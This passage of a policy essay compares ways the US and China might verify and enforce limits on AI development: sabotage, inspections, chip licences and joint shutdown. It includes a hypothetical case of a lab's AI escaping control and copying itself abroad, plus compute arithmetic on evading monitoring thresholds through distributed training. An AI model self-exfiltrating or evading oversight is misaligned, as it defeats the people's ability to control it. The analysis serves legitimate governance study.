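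Threats could speed this up. A country that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its projects, disperse them and secure its networks. Barnett and Scher warn that without early agreements against secrecy, countries may never be able to trust that others have no undetectable projects. They also question whether sabotage can keep working, since each side may fix one weakness after another until no methods are left. A strategy that starts with threats could therefore lose its leverage just as inspection became harder. Inspection data would also become more dangerous to share as states got better at sabotage, because a skilled saboteur can do more damage with the same floor plan.

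Starting with an agreement is also difficult, because governments sign more readily when they are frightened. SALT I came ten years after the Cuban missile crisis and after a long build-up of missiles. Yet the same package limited missile defences before either side had built many, which was easier than getting them to dismantle finished systems. The recent record is also mixed. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, states have not already threatened or sabotaged each other's AI projects. The US-China dialogue on AI began in 2026 without any such public threat, but it hasn't produced inspections.

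It is probably best to begin with the joint measures that are easy to introduce now and would be hard to introduce later. Both countries already have hackers, satellites and missiles, so they can bargain without first building up their threats. They could promise not to conceal data centres, and they could start registering chips while most large clusters are still visible. Rendall and colleagues also propose bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. They point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither country gained from an accident on the other side.

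Inspections could follow, and a joint shutdown should come last because it depends on the earlier steps. Scher and colleagues describe how an agreement already in force might phase the declarations. States would have ten days to declare and centralise clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents, and another 30 days for those above 10,000. This phasing would give inspectors time to catch up, but also give a cheating state time to hide chips.

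### Five test cases

The table compares the combinations in five situations, with sabotage guided only by spying as the baseline. Ordinary spying continues in every combination. The judgements are rough, and those on joint shutdown assume a working mechanism, which does not yet exist.

| Case | Spying and sabotage | Spying and inspection | Inspection and threatened sabotage | Joint shutdown without inspection | Inspection and joint shutdown |
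|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared giant data centre | Can damage it, but may misjudge its purpose | Good warning, no way to stop it | Good evidence, but an attack risks war | Quick, but the owner will dispute the evidence | Strongest |
| Secret site | Weak, because spies must find it first | Best chance of finding and confirming it | Can stop it once found, at high risk | Works only if its chips need licences | The same, with a better chance of finding it |
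| Training spread over many sites | Weak, with too many targets | Weak if the sites are small | Weak, with too many targets | Fairly good if all the chips need licences | Best, with the same condition |
| Loss of control at one lab | Dangerous, because help may look like an attack | Helps others believe a warning | The lab's government may hide the accident | Good if that government asks for help | Best, unless the AI has already spread |
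| Third state outside the deal | Possible, with the usual risks | Only if the state admits inspectors | Some leverage over a weak state, little over a nuclear power | Almost none | Almost none, unless the state joins |

For a declared giant data centre, nearly all the difficulty is in finding out what it is doing and stopping it without a war. Inspection directly addresses the first problem, and joint shutdown the second. The threat of sabotage helps only if the owner blocks the inspectors or refuses to shut the data centre down.

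A secret site must first be found, and the best hope is a tip followed by a quick inspection. A day's notice would give the host enough time to delete files but not to remove thousands of chips unnoticed, especially since the MIRI draft would let officials watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. If the host refused entry, the other country would be left with sanctions or sabotage.

Training spread over many small sites may be the hardest case. The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that one such cluster would need two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run, but 24 clusters working together could reach it in about a month if they lost no time exchanging data. Those 384 chips would have cost about $12 million in 2025. In practice, slow connections would make the run longer. The draft also forbids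 this kind of distributed training, but inspectors would have trouble noticing it, and saboteurs would have to find and damage many ordinary-looking rooms. A joint shutdown has an advantage here because a licence built into each chip would work wherever the chip was, though not against older or smuggled chips without licences.

The two governments' interests are closest when one laboratory loses control of its AI, since neither wants a rival's AI to escape. The AI's owner would normally be the best source of information and the quickest to act. Threats of sabotage could discourage the owner from reporting the accident, because a report might invite an attack. An agreed shutdown gives the owner a reason to report and makes reporting safer. If the AI had already copied itself to computers abroad, stopping the original data centre would not be enough, and the countries would have to search for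 copies together. Barnett and Scher recommend having several independent ways to shut down a data centre and suggest that governments prepare through joint exercises.

A third state could undo an agreement between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect that without worldwide enforcement the next country would catch up with the frontier, probably within a couple of years. Inspectors can't enter that country without its consent, and the two superpowers have no agreed way to shut down its data centres. They could refuse to sell it chips or rent it computing, and offer both if it joined. If that failed, they could share intelligence and threaten sabotage together. This might work against a small country that depended on imported chips. It would be much more dangerous against Russia, which has nuclear weapons and would be just as able to retaliate against two countries as against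 one.
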